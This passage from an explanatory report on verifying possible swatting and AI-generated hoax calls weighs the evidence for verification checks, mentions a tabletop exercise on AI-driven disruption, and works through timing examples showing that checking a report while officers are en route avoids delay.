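| Volunteer teams | Field record: Haiti and Turkey, mainly for locating reports | None documented here |
| Sending a first crew | Field record: Salina | Yes, when inspectors reached the Lancaster bridge |

These records probably make the checks look better than they are. A police chief has good reason to mention that a caller invented a classroom, but when a hoaxer names a real one, the news may report only that the call drew a large police response. The records also don't show how many genuine callers gave a wrong room number, which a center would need to know before relying on this check.

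In the closest controlled test, Chen and colleagues used a majority vote of AI models, which failed because the models shared the same mistakes. The test doesn't show how well a call-taker can tell independent witness reports from copies.

Exercises could fill some of the gap. In January 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Fairfax County, Virginia, took public safety officials through scenarios involving AI-generated disruption. Beforehand, 87% of the emergency responders surveyed were at most slightly concerned about such disruption. Reddish, who worked for the center, says that the great majority of participants were significantly more worried afterwards. The exercise measured their concern, but a similar one could test which checks distinguish genuine calls from synthetic ones.

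### Does checking delay help?

A call-taker can send a crew and check the report while the crew is on its way. If the crew waits for the check and the report is genuine, someone could die because of the delay.

Suppose a patrol car needs six minutes to reach a school, and phoning the school takes two. If the call-taker phones before sending the car, the car arrives after eight minutes. If the call-taker sends the car immediately and phones while it is on the way, it arrives after six, and the officers have the answer four minutes before they get there. A ten-minute check wouldn't delay them either, but they would arrive before it was finished.

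The same approach works for a larger response. Say a tactical team is 15 minutes away, and the first officers need six minutes to arrive and three to look around. If the team leaves immediately, the officers can still call it off after nine minutes, and no time is lost if the report is real. If the team waits for their report, it arrives after 24 minutes instead of 15. Sending it immediately is safer for the people at the school, but it takes the team away from other emergencies and puts more police cars on the road at speed.

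Checking a report while responders are on their way still takes staff time. The professional standard is for US centers to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds, and dozens of major cities have missed it for years, according to Type Investigations (2026). A call-taker who spends two minutes phoning a school may leave another caller waiting.

A second person can make the check if one is available. APCO's *What Public Safety Telecommunicators (PSTs) Need to Know About Swatting One-Pager* tells call-takers to notify a supervisor about a suspected hoax. The supervisor could phone the school while the call-taker stays on the line with the caller. If only one person is on duty at night, that dispatcher may have to ask the officers to call the school from the car.
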